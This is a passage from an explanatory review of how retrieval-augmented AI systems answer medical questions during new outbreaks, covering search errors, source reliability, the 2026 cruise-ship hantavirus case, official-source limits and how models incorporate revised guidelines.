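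When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned pages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described her. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models gave the length of the illness, but with it they gave the length of the flu season, probably because the retrieved passages were about population trends. This second error could easily happen in an outbreak, when most of the early documents are case counts and very few are about caring for individual patients.

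Kim and colleagues then trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove passages that looked irrelevant. They also added query reformulation, in which the model wrote a first answer that became the new search query. Neither change helped consistently by itself, but together they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on one set of exam questions and 8.2 on the hardest.

Both repairs may work less well on a new disease. The filter kept only about two thirds of the relevant passages. That loss is tolerable when there are several, but on a new disease the filter might discard the only one. Reformulation raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, as judged by the filter rather than by experts. But it relies on the model's first answer, which comes from stored knowledge. A model trained before November 2022 might answer a question about mpox by describing monkeypox as it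 was in 2021, or some other pox, and the search would then look for similar passages.

### Web search or a fixed medical collection?

A web search avoids some of these problems. Li and Zhu compared it with fixed collections, using GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. On questions about biomedical research, accuracy was 36.7% without retrieval, 60.2% with Bing web search and 68.5% with a medical collection of PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks. On US exam questions, accuracy was almost the same with web search (66.3%) as with the medical collection (67.0%).

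The research questions gave the fixed collection a large advantage because their creators had written them from PubMed abstracts, so the answers were already in PubMed. In the first weeks of an outbreak, the answer would more likely be on a health agency's website and not in PubMed. This result is therefore weak evidence about which approach is better for a new disease.

Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, found a small advantage for web retrieval. They tested nine models in six languages on 125 questions from Spanish exams for resident doctors. The table shows average accuracy in four of these languages when all the retrieved documents were in English.

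| Language of the question | No retrieval (%) | Fixed collections (%) | Web search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Spanish | 69.4 | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| Basque | 55.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| Kazakh | 54.4 | 62.5 | 66.9 |

Web search and the fixed collections perform almost equally well in English, but web search leads by more than 4 points in Basque and Kazakh. Part of that lead may be due to better queries, because a model wrote queries suited to the question before searching the web, while the documents from the fixed collections came from an earlier benchmark with its own search method.

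Larger models gained less from retrieval. Yeginbergen and colleagues report that retrieved evidence lowered accuracy by 2.4% on average in models with 70 billion parameters or more. But one of these models, Qwen2.5-72B, gained 12 points in both Basque and Kazakh from English web pages. This fits the earlier pattern that retrieval helps most where the model's own knowledge is weakest.

The researchers also tried searching in the language of the question. For Spanish, French and Italian, this worked slightly worse than searching in English. For Basque and Kazakh, the best method was to retrieve half the documents in English and half in the local language, which brought accuracy close to that of the other languages. The same mixture lowered accuracy in Spanish, French and Italian.

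Little specialist text is available outside English. PubMed supplied 18.8% of the English web results and Wikipedia 11.2%, but in the other languages they supplied less than 0.03%.

### When the first report is in a local language

For exam questions, a system can reasonably search in English unless the question is in a language like Basque, because the medicine is settled and someone has already described it in English. This approach can fail for a new disease, because the first report of an outbreak may exist in only one language, and an English search cannot find a document that nobody has translated.

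An English search can miss documents about clade I mpox, which has mostly affected Central Africa. The official language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is French, and older French documents call the disease "variole du singe", which shares no words with "monkeypox" or "mpox". A local health bulletin could be the only source on a new cluster of cases for days. Models read French well, but if the bulletin were in Kazakh, the system would need to search in Kazakh, using the local name of the disease, and then rely on a model that is much less accurate in that language.

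For an outbreak, it seems sensible to search in English and in the main languages of the affected area, whatever language the doctor uses. In French or Spanish, this might slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, but that is probably worth accepting to find the only document that exists. None of these studies tested this approach on a real outbreak.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

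The simplest remedy is a list of alternative names. If the list records that mpox and monkeypox are the same disease, and that clade I used to be called the Congo Basin clade, the system can search for the old and new names together. During the Covid-19 pandemic, *A Comprehensive Dictionary and Term Variation Analysis for COVID-19 and SARS-CoV-2* (2020) collected the names in use for the disease and the virus, including many that existing medical vocabularies lacked. People had to check the entries by hand, though, and such a list lacks any names introduced since its last update.

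Another remedy is to rank by date as well as relevance. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this on medical and legal questions where the right answer had changed. They counted how often an outdated document made a model give up an answer that it had got right without retrieval. Reranking reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list. The test also involved sorting only one current document and two outdated ones per search, which is much easier than the mpox ranking above. On real websites, a recent date may not mean that the information is current, because a page may get a new date when someone corrects a typing error.

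How much weight a system gives to an article's date also matters. *META-RAG* (2025) scores medical articles from 1 to 7 by type of publication and adds at most one point for being recent. That is sensible for settled medicine, but in an outbreak the newest evidence is often a case report. Case reports rank near the bottom of most such scales, and one extra point would not raise one above an older trial.

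A more ambitious approach tracks which document replaces which. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) does this for American guidelines on breast and prostate cancer. The system follows the headings of each guideline instead of cutting the text into passages of fixed length, and it flags recommendations that a later version has changed. The researchers tested it on questions that mention an outdated recommendation alongside the current one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.3% of its answers were fully correct, compared with 43.5% to 50.9% for three ordinary retrieval systems. But Gemini without retrieval scored 56.5%, and with another model, DeepSeek-R1, plain word matching scored 62.0% and SentryLine only 50.9%. Its advantage on outdated guidance is therefore uncertain, even with a tidy corpus of 57 documents from a single publisher.

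There is less evidence for repeated search than one might expect. Li and Zhu did not test it, and Guan and colleagues got mixed results with search tools, but those results do not isolate the effect of searching more than once. The gene example from *BioHarness* suggests that searching again is useless if every query contains the same wrong name. It should help when the first search turns up the right name. If a doctor asks about monkeypox, the first search might find a page from 2023, when WHO was still using both names, and a second search for "mpox" could then find the guidance that replaced that page.

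## Judging sources while the evidence is still new

A search about an outbreak may return a WHO notice, a hospital's copy of an older notice, an unreviewed paper and a clinic's advertisement, and the system has to choose which to rely on. For settled medicine, designers can borrow the ranking doctors use. Systematic reviews, which gather every study of a question using a method fixed in advance, rank highest, along with guidelines. Randomised trials come next, followed by studies that compare patients without randomly assigning treatment. Case reports and expert opinion rank lowest.

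The order makes sense because the methods near the top leave less room for chance and wishful thinking, but those methods also take longer. The first passenger on the Hondius fell ill on 6 April 2026 and WHO heard of the outbreak on 2 May, so for nearly four weeks there was no evidence to rank. For some weeks after that, almost all the new evidence belonged at the bottom of the ranking.

Older studies are still useful when the virus is already known. WHO combined data from earlier outbreaks in Argentina with the 13 cases from the ship to estimate an average incubation period of 22 days. But even a good study from 2020 cannot help a doctor decide which passengers to test.

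### How GRADE rates certainty

Many guideline panels use a finer tool called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They use it to rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are prone to bias, have conflicting results, cover different patients or treatments from those the guideline addresses, or include too few people, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of non-randomised studies, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

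Suppose a panel asked whether 42 days of quarantine for close contacts of Hondius patients prevents more infections than 35 days. No trial exists, so the evidence would start with a rating of low. WHO used its incubation data to estimate a 96% probability that releasing a contact would be safe after 42 days, and a 91% probability after 35. These estimates are based on so few cases that the panel would probably lower the rating to very low.

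GRADE separates the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of the evidence, since strength also depends on harms, costs and what patients value. WHO recommended 42 days for high-risk contacts despite low-certainty evidence, as a precaution against a disease that can kill and has no specific treatment. A system that discards low-certainty passages would discard this recommendation, even though nothing better existed.

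### What appears in the first weeks

Most early documents about an outbreak are situation reports or interim guidance. A situation report is an agency's dated summary of cases, deaths and what investigators think is happening. Interim guidance is advice an agency issues before the evidence is complete and expects to change. The usual ranking has no obvious place for either, except perhaps as expert opinion.

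Scientists also post preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed yet, and sometimes just data with a short commentary. A preprint can be careful work or, as with the invented disease bixonimania, a fabrication. In the Hondius outbreak, scientists posted a preliminary analysis of the virus's genetic sequences, which Outbreak Observatory lists under 10 May and WHO cited three days later. The sequences were nearly identical, which suggested that the outbreak began with one or very few infections from animals. A system that admitted only peer-reviewed papers would have missed evidence that WHO was already using.

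Peer-reviewed papers can also be unreliable. In May 2020 the Lancet published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, and within days WHO paused its own trial of the drug. The journal retracted the study on 4 June after three of its authors said they could no longer vouch for the data. A retraction formally withdraws a paper, but it does not change copies stored elsewhere, such as one already in a hospital's search index.

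### Two months of hantavirus documents

The first of WHO's five notices on the outbreak was *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), and the last was *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026). EMPHNET's *WHO’s response to hantavirus cases linked to a cruise ship* reproduces a briefing from the first week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alerted American doctors with the advisory *2026 Multi-country Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship* (2026). NEJM Clinician (2026) summarised the first journal report.

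| Date (2026) | Document | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | First notice (WHO) | Seven cases, two confirmed; a hantavirus of unknown species |
| 7 May | Briefing (EMPHNET) | Eight cases, five confirmed; the species is Andes virus |
| 8 May | Second notice (WHO) | Eight cases, six confirmed; WHO drops a suspected case after negative tests |
| 8 May | Advisory to doctors (CDC) | US advice on testing and isolation |
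| 10 May | Sequence analysis (Outbreak Observatory) | Nearly identical viruses in different patients |
| 13 May | Third notice (WHO) | 11 cases, eight confirmed and one with contradictory tests |
| 15 May | Change to the count (WHO) | WHO removes the case with contradictory tests |
| 17 May | Guidance on contacts (WHO) | WHO updates its advice on managing contacts |
| 20 May | First journal report (Outbreak Observatory) | Ten cases, with data to 13 May |
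| 28 May | Fourth notice (WHO) | 13 cases, 11 confirmed; WHO assumes that airborne spread is possible |
| 2 July | Final notice (WHO) | 13 cases, 12 confirmed; no further spread expected |

Case counts are easy to misread. On 13 May the total of 11 included a passenger with one positive and one negative test. WHO removed that passenger two days later, but by 18 May the total was 11 again, with nine confirmed and two probable cases, according to *Outbreak Updates* (2026) from TravelHealthPro, a British travel health service. The journal report gives ten cases for 13 May, probably because it leaves out the passenger with contradictory tests. On 2 July CNA's *WHO declares cruise ship-linked hantavirus outbreak over* (2026) gave 12 confirmed cases, while Turner's *The hantavirus outbreak is over, WHO declares* (2026) gave 13 people sickened. Both figures were correct, because only CNA's was limited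 to confirmed cases.

The CDC's advisory and WHO's notice of the same day both give a fatality figure of 38%, but the figures measure different things. The advisory's figure is an estimate for hantavirus patients with severe respiratory symptoms, based on earlier cases. The notice's figure is the three deaths among the ship's eight cases, a ratio that had fallen to 23% by July. A model that used one document to confirm the other would mistake a coincidence for confirmation.

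False claims spread at the same time. HIFA's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is Resurrecting Covid-Era Misinformation Tactics* (2026) reproduces parts of a New York Times article of 12 May. Some X users called the outbreak a hoax designed to influence American elections, and others said that hantavirus was a side effect of the Covid vaccine. Researchers who track such content told the newspaper that the claims had been viewed millions of times on X, TikTok and other platforms. Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates the health information network HIFA, added that when he asked ChatGPT about the election story, it answered clearly that there was no credible evidence for it. That is one question to one chatbot, but it seems plausible that crude hoaxes are the easier part of the problem. A model can treat the election story as doubtful without any information about the outbreak, but it needs such information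 to determine whether there are ten cases or 11.

### The same search on 5 May and 29 May

The publication dates show what a doctor's search could have found on two days in the same month.

| Question | Best answer on 5 May | Best answer on 29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Which virus is it? | A hantavirus, species not yet known | Andes virus |
| How many cases are there? | Seven | 13 |
| Where did the first patient catch it? | Not known | On land before boarding, but not in Chile |
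| How does it pass between people? | Rarely, going by past outbreaks of Andes virus | By contact or through the air; WHO is unsure of the main route |

The difficulty on 5 May was that little information was available. WHO had published its first notice only the day before, and most other pages could only repeat it. A good system would have given the few known facts and said that the species was still unknown.

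On 29 May, several different case counts were online. WHO's new notice gave 13 cases, but its earlier notices were still available, and those of 4, 8 and 13 May all had the same title. An alert from the Pennsylvania Department of Health (2026) gave nine cases as of 11 May. An anonymous website, Hantavirus Tracker's *MV Hondius Cluster* (2026), still showed eight cases and a last update of 8 May, next to a statement that its data came from WHO and the CDC. Nearly all of these figures were correct when published.

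Sorting by date would have helped only partly, because one CDC advisory had three dates. The agency's website dates it to 8 May, CDC (2026) told laboratories it was issued on 9 May, and a copy on the Iowa health department's website, CDC's *2026 Multi-country Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship* (2026), is stamped 11 May. A system that prefers newer documents might take the Iowa copy for an update. Following links could also lead a system to older information. The advisory's reference list includes a WHO notice of 8 May, but the link leads to the notice of 4 May, which has one fewer case and doesn't name the species.

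### Links to private clinics

Businesses that sell treatments also compete to appear in search results. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy, conditions for which many clinics sell unproven stem cell treatments. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links (Simon Fraser University, *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots*, 2026). Of these links, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to for-profit providers, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

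The share of for-profit links was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. These differences are so large that the problem probably depends on how each company selects its sources, and the companies with higher shares could reduce them.

Of the for-profit links, 17.3% went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, although nobody had asked about it. By the study's percentages, that is about 200 links, slightly more than the total for public institutions. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells to appear in related searches.

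The researchers classified the sources, so these figures do not show how many answers were wrong. A chatbot can link to a clinic and still explain that the treatment is unproven. The questions also concerned a field full of sellers. A new outbreak may have none in its first week, but they arrive quickly. American regulators were already sending warning letters to sellers of false Covid-19 cures in March 2020.

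### "Use only official sources"

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. It also advises them to follow the links and talk to their doctor. Limiting the sources this way would have excluded the election hoax, the anonymous tracker and the stem cell clinics. It would have worked fairly well for the Hondius outbreak, because WHO published quickly, dated its notices and corrected them in public.

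The rule does not help when official sources disagree. On 8 May the CDC recommended an airborne infection isolation room for any patient with suspected or confirmed Andes virus. WHO called for airborne precautions only during procedures that can spray fine particles into the air. WHO was more cautious about spread before symptoms, writing that it could not be entirely ruled out, while the CDC described people as "generally only infectious while symptomatic". By 13 May WHO had moved closer to the CDC's advice, asking hospitals to use a single, well-ventilated room with the doors closed and to give staff respirators.

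Sometimes the best answer draws on both WHO and the CDC. Under WHO's rule, the former passenger who woke up with a fever on 20 May should be tested again. The CDC adds that tests can miss the virus in the first 72 hours of symptoms and that doctors often repeat them after that, so a negative result that morning would not have ruled out infection. The agencies also differ on how long after exposure symptoms can appear. The CDC gives an incubation period of 4 to 42 days, whereas WHO's notice allows for symptoms up to eight weeks after exposure, although it asks contacts to watch for them for only 42 days. If someone left the ship on 10 May and fell ill in the last week of June, the system's answer on whether they needed a second test could depend on which page it found.

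A doctor would normally follow their own country's health agency, since advice that is right in one country can be wrong in another. That works only as long as the agency follows the evidence.

### When an official page changes for other reasons

In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines, where it had told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency now called that claim not evidence-based, arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people had found no link. A health department spokesman defended the new page as "gold standard" science.

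The agency misuses uncertainty in its argument. No study can rule out every possible effect, because any estimate has a margin of error that could include a very small one. If that were required, nobody could ever call a medicine safe. Researchers can, however, use large studies with consistent results to show that any effect must be too small to matter. In GRADE, they can express this as high certainty of little or no difference.

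The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., oversees the CDC and has long criticised vaccines. In *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that he made false, misleading or baseless claims about autism, vaccination and other subjects. On 10 August 2026, President Trump signed an order to revamp the federal childhood vaccine schedule, according to the American Hospital Association's page *CDC informs clinicians of available testing for suspected hantavirus infection*, which also lists other news. A week later, Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence that vaccines cause autism, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

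Many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some are writing their own material, according to *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026). There is also a dispute over who may write the official advice. A court had blocked Kennedy's appointees from a federal vaccine panel, and in October the government asked an appeals court to overturn that decision, according to a news item listed by Viral Truths, a vaccine information site.

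Until recently, a chatbot naming an official agency looked like progress. In *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, Washington and Yilma describe how Yilma put 11 false claims to three chatbots on three occasions in 2023 and 2024. At first ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only for questions about Covid or vaccines, but by 2024 it named them on a broader range of health topics. A designer who concluded from that period that every page on the CDC's website could be trusted would now trust its autism page as much as its hantavirus advisory.

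### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information, on 29 September 2026. It uses Google's AI and draws on more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources", so it is a large public trial of relying only on official sources.

Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. It got some right and some wrong, she reported the day after the launch in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better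 informed than any doctor in the country".

Some of the wrong answers may have ordinary causes, such as a search that missed the right page. But better search cannot fix errors caused by limiting the corpus to government sources. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, even a perfect search of federal websites will find the CDC's rewritten page but not the American Academy of Pediatrics' reply, which contradicts it.

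One person's 37 questions are a small sample, and the chatbot was changing that week. The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that the chatbot at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering certain political questions while still rejecting some of his other claims. Someone who gets a different answer to the same question a few days later cannot know whether it reflects new evidence or new instructions from the operator.

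A better rule would probably depend on the question. WHO sets its own case definition and a national agency decides what it currently recommends, so their official pages are the right sources for those facts, even if the advice is bad. Whether a vaccine causes autism is a scientific question, so a system should compare bodies that reached their conclusions separately and not count copies as further support. Pennsylvania's alert, for example, repeated the CDC's text, which took its case numbers from WHO, so finding the same count on all three websites is hardly better than finding it on one.

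### Putting expert consensus first

Another remedy is to give each kind of source a fixed role. In *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for doctors who treat long COVID, the symptoms that can persist for months after an infection. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that searching all of PubMed gave less appropriate answers than searching a small set of guidance and good reviews.

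Their chatbot always retrieves 25 passages from eight consensus and guidance documents. By default, it also adds up to ten recent PubMed articles, 15 records from a clinical trial register, and results from randomised trials in living systematic reviews, which researchers update as new trials appear. The doctor can switch these additional sources off. The trial results come with GRADE ratings. The model structures its answer around the consensus documents and labels each reference by type. If a doctor's search filters exclude every article, the system reports that it found nothing instead of loosening the filters without telling the doctor.

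The researchers compared the new chatbot with OpenEvidence on 50 questions chosen by six experts. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5. The new chatbot averaged 4.31 and OpenEvidence 4.27, a difference that chance could easily produce with 50 questions. Three OpenEvidence answers received the lowest possible score on at least one measure, while none of the new chatbot's did.

GPT-4o is a weak choice of judge because it is an old model whose stored knowledge of long COVID ends years before the newest papers the chatbot can retrieve. Wu and colleagues mention no reference answers for it to check against, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its stored knowledge. They describe the results as a sign of feasibility, not superiority, and six experts are now writing reference answers and reviewing the chatbots' output. Wu and colleagues also did not test the system without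 its consensus documents, so the study cannot show that putting them first made any difference.

For long COVID the design is sensible, because experts have had years to write consensus documents and there are many weak studies to rank below them. A new outbreak has no consensus document to put first. The nearest substitute on 5 May would have been an older guideline on hantaviruses, and giving it priority would have made the ship's own notices secondary. A designer could instead put the latest WHO notice first, as long as someone replaces it whenever WHO publishes a new one.

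### Automatic grading

In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that uses an automated adaptation of GRADE to rate the certainty of the literature behind an answer. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reports the company's argument that language models tend to give a small observational study the same weight as a large blinded trial, and that expert panels have time to grade only a fraction of the questions doctors ask.

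GRADE is a respected method, but that does not make an automated version of it accurate. GRADE depends on judgement, for instance about whether patients in a trial resemble the patient in the clinic, and trained reviewers often disagree. A useful test would compare the automatic grades with those of expert panels on questions that neither the model nor its developers had seen.

In an outbreak, even perfectly accurate evidence grades would be of limited help in choosing between sources. For example, WHO's and the CDC's advice on isolation rooms would probably both be graded low or very low. A doctor who saw those grades would still have a reason to check the advice again next week.

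### Faster reviews of the evidence

Models can also help people who write reviews produce better evidence sooner. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*. Four doctors and a pharmacist at Japan's national centre for infectious diseases filled in a standard form about papers on mpox. Each of them had a summary by OpenAI's o3 model for some papers and read the others unaided.

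The participants completed 20 tasks, nine of them with a summary. They took 27.5 minutes on average with the model and 34.5 without it. Adjusted for differences between people and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost. The model probably saves time, but the trial was too small to establish this.

Accuracy was 100% in both groups, but with only nine tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 28%. One specialist, the paper's first author, judged whether each summary had the right meaning, without knowing which group it came from. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. The papers averaged 3,365 words, so that was probably about half the text, and the input would often have left out an exception or limitation stated near the end.

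The trial did not test whether a model can find the right papers or judge their quality. Eight minutes per paper would add up to weeks of work in a pandemic with thousands of papers, but in the first week of the Hondius outbreak there were hardly any papers to extract data from.

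## When new guidance contradicts what the model learned

On 1 March 2024 the CDC dropped its advice that people with Covid-19 stay home for at least five days, according to Sacramento County's *CDC Updates Respiratory Virus Guidance*. By then the five-day rule was more than two years old, and schools, employers and newspapers had repeated it widely. A model trained on that text almost certainly learned the old rule. If a search retrieves the new guidance, the model's answer depends on how it combines the two.

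Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and *Task Matters* (2025) and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) classify it the same way. In a context-memory conflict, the retrieved text contradicts the model's stored knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, the retrieved texts contradict each other, for example when a search returns both the old CDC page and the new one. Stored knowledge can also contradict itself. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that four small open models gave an older fact at rates between 4% and 10%, depending on the model, even though they could give the newer one when the prompt contained a cue about time.

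Models may keep relying on outdated knowledge or defer too much to flawed text, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out.

### The isolation rule before and after

The old rule below comes from CDC's *Isolation and Precautions for People with COVID-19* (2022) and the new one from CDC's *Preventing Spread of Respiratory Viruses When You're Sick*. Under the old rule, day 0 was the day symptoms began. Under both rules, a fever counts as gone only if the person is not taking medicine to lower it.

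| Situation | August 2022 | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | Home through day 5, then until symptoms improve and the fever has been gone for 24 hours | Home until symptoms have been improving, and the fever has been gone, for 24 hours |
| Shortness of breath, a hospital stay or a weak immune system | Home through day 10 or longer | No separate minimum |
| Positive test without symptoms | Home through day 5 | Precautions for five days |
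| After going back | Mask through day 10, or until two negative tests 48 hours apart | Precautions for five days, such as a mask, distance, cleaner air or testing |

The new page asks people without symptoms to take precautions but leaves readers to infer that these people need not stay home. The Virginia Department of Health's *Preventing Spread of Respiratory Viruses When You're Sick* states this explicitly.

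Suppose a teacher with mild Covid-19 asks a chatbot on a Thursday morning whether she can go back to work. Her symptoms began on Monday, her fever ended on Tuesday evening, and she has felt steadily better since. She doesn't mention any medicine. Here are four answers she might get.

- Keeps the old rule: "No. Stay home through Saturday, which is day 5, and wear a mask through day 10."
- Blends old and new: "Yes. The CDC no longer asks for five days at home. You can go back if you have had no fever for 24 hours without medicine and your symptoms are improving. Wear a mask through day 10."
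- Drops a condition: "Yes. The CDC no longer asks for five days at home. You have had no fever for 24 hours and you are feeling better, so you can go back today. Take extra precautions for the next five days."
- Correct: "Yes, as long as you have not taken anything to lower your temperature in the past 24 hours. For the next five days, take extra precautions, such as wearing a well-fitting mask and keeping your distance. If the fever returns or you feel worse, stay home again."

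Under the old rule, the teacher would miss two days of work. The blended answer is harmless for her because she would only wear a mask a few days longer than necessary. But a colleague whose fever lasts until day 8 would take precautions for only a day or two, instead of five, if they stopped wearing a mask after day 10. The answer that omits the condition about medicine could be the most harmful of the four, because a teacher who took paracetamol at breakfast might go to school with a fever she cannot feel.

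The CDC's *Respiratory Virus Guidance Update Frequently Asked Questions* justifies the change by citing wider immunity, better vaccines and treatments, fewer severe cases and the drawbacks of long isolation. The agency did not find that people stop being contagious sooner. A model therefore has to discard the five-day rule but keep the fact that some people can still infect others after they return to normal activities. It also has to apply the new guidance only to the people it covers. A nurse with the same symptoms would need a different document, because the CDC has separate guidance for healthcare settings.

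### Recognising a change and applying all of it

Researchers can score the four answers separately for recognition, clinical correctness and full incorporation. An answer shows recognition if it reflects the direction of the change, and it is clinically correct if it is consistent with the current recommendation. To fully incorporate the revision, it must contain every clinically important part, including who the revision applies to and under what conditions. Every answer except the one that keeps the old rule shows recognition, but only the correct one fully incorporates the revision.

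*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, October 2026) uses these measures. Its test, ChronoEvo, starts from the 3,411 guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench. GPT-5 selected pairs in which the later document directly revised the earlier one, and 379 of these pairs had usable full texts. GPT-5 then listed the recommendations that had changed in substance and, in a separate pass, checked each one against both documents. Of the 1,849 recommendations it listed, 1,709 passed.

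The researchers sorted the revisions into 12 kinds. Additions were the most common (541), followed by changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152) and the strength or certainty of a recommendation (149). The rest were threshold changes (116), wider patient groups (104), monitoring changes (76), removals (75), replacements (73), narrower patient groups (65) and other revisions (17).

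The study used three evidence conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model saw only the clinical topic. In the prior-only condition, it also saw the old recommendation and its year. In the full-evidence condition, it saw the old recommendation and an excerpt from the new guideline, and was instructed to update the recommendation. The main results come from this last condition, which is much easier than real use because the model doesn't have to search and can tell from the prompt that something may have changed.

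Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models, ten of which appear below. GPT-5 graded the answers.

| Model | Recognition (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Full incorporation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
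| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

The researchers emphasise the gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it, which is 20.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. Some gap is inevitable, because an answer can reflect a change without covering all of it. Clinical correctness probably matters more to a doctor. Even with the new evidence in the prompt, about one in twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was clinically incorrect, and roughly another 14% were correct but incomplete.

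Larger models did better overall, but the gap barely narrowed. Moving from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 32B raised full incorporation by 4.7 points but narrowed the gap by only 1.5 points, a change that could easily be chance. The larger of two Mistral models, however, incorporated slightly fewer revisions than the smaller one. The MedGemma results show that medical training did not solve the problem either.

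### What goes missing

Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of one small model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. It did worst on replacements, recognising 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporating only 41.1%. It did best on removals, fully incorporating 72.0%, perhaps because the model has less to carry over when a guideline only withdraws a recommendation. These percentages are rough because they are based on 73 replacements and 75 removals. The difference between replacements and removals was statistically significant, but the differences across all 12 kinds of change were not.

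Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate the new recommendation in 41.5% of its answers. It fairly rarely kept the old rule: 5.9% of all answers wrongly kept outdated content, and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations. At least about three quarters of the incomplete answers did neither. Common errors included leaving out a condition, applying only part of the revision, and getting the patient group or the strength of the recommendation wrong. Longer new recommendations were also harder to incorporate in full. The teacher's chatbot is therefore more likely to leave out the condition about medicine than to keep recommending five days at home.

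This also helps explain why a stronger prompt did so little. When the researchers explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence, outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and mixtures of old and new fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose by 2.4 points. Full incorporation rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A prompt that asks the model to list every condition before answering might do better, but this experiment did not test one.

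### Can a model grade this?

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so any blind spot it has could affect all three stages. Zeng and colleagues therefore asked two surgeons to judge 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. The surgeons found that 92.3% recognised the change, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the revision. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically incorrect, which suggests that the missing parts often mattered.

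GPT-5 graded 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporating the new guidance, about five percentage points more than the surgeons did. It agreed with their joint verdict on full incorporation 85.3% of the time, nearly as often as the surgeons had agreed with each other before discussing their differences (88.0%). The sample deliberately included extra cases of the harder types, so its percentages do not apply to the whole test. One surgeon was orthopaedic and the other cardiac, so many of the guidelines were presumably outside their fields.

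A second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly the same gap for Qwen3-4B (31.4 points against 32.3). This is somewhat reassuring, but both graders and the three highest-scoring models come from OpenAI.

Two features of the test may make models look worse than they are. The prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, but the grader marked answers down for omissions. GPT-5 also verified each revision against the full guidelines, whereas the models saw only an excerpt from the new guideline. If the excerpt lacked a condition, a model could have incorporated it only from memory. Neither problem is likely to explain all the errors, but the 22% of revisions that GPT-5.6 Sol did not fully incorporate should not be read as the rate of dangerous answers.

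### Retrieval and preference training together

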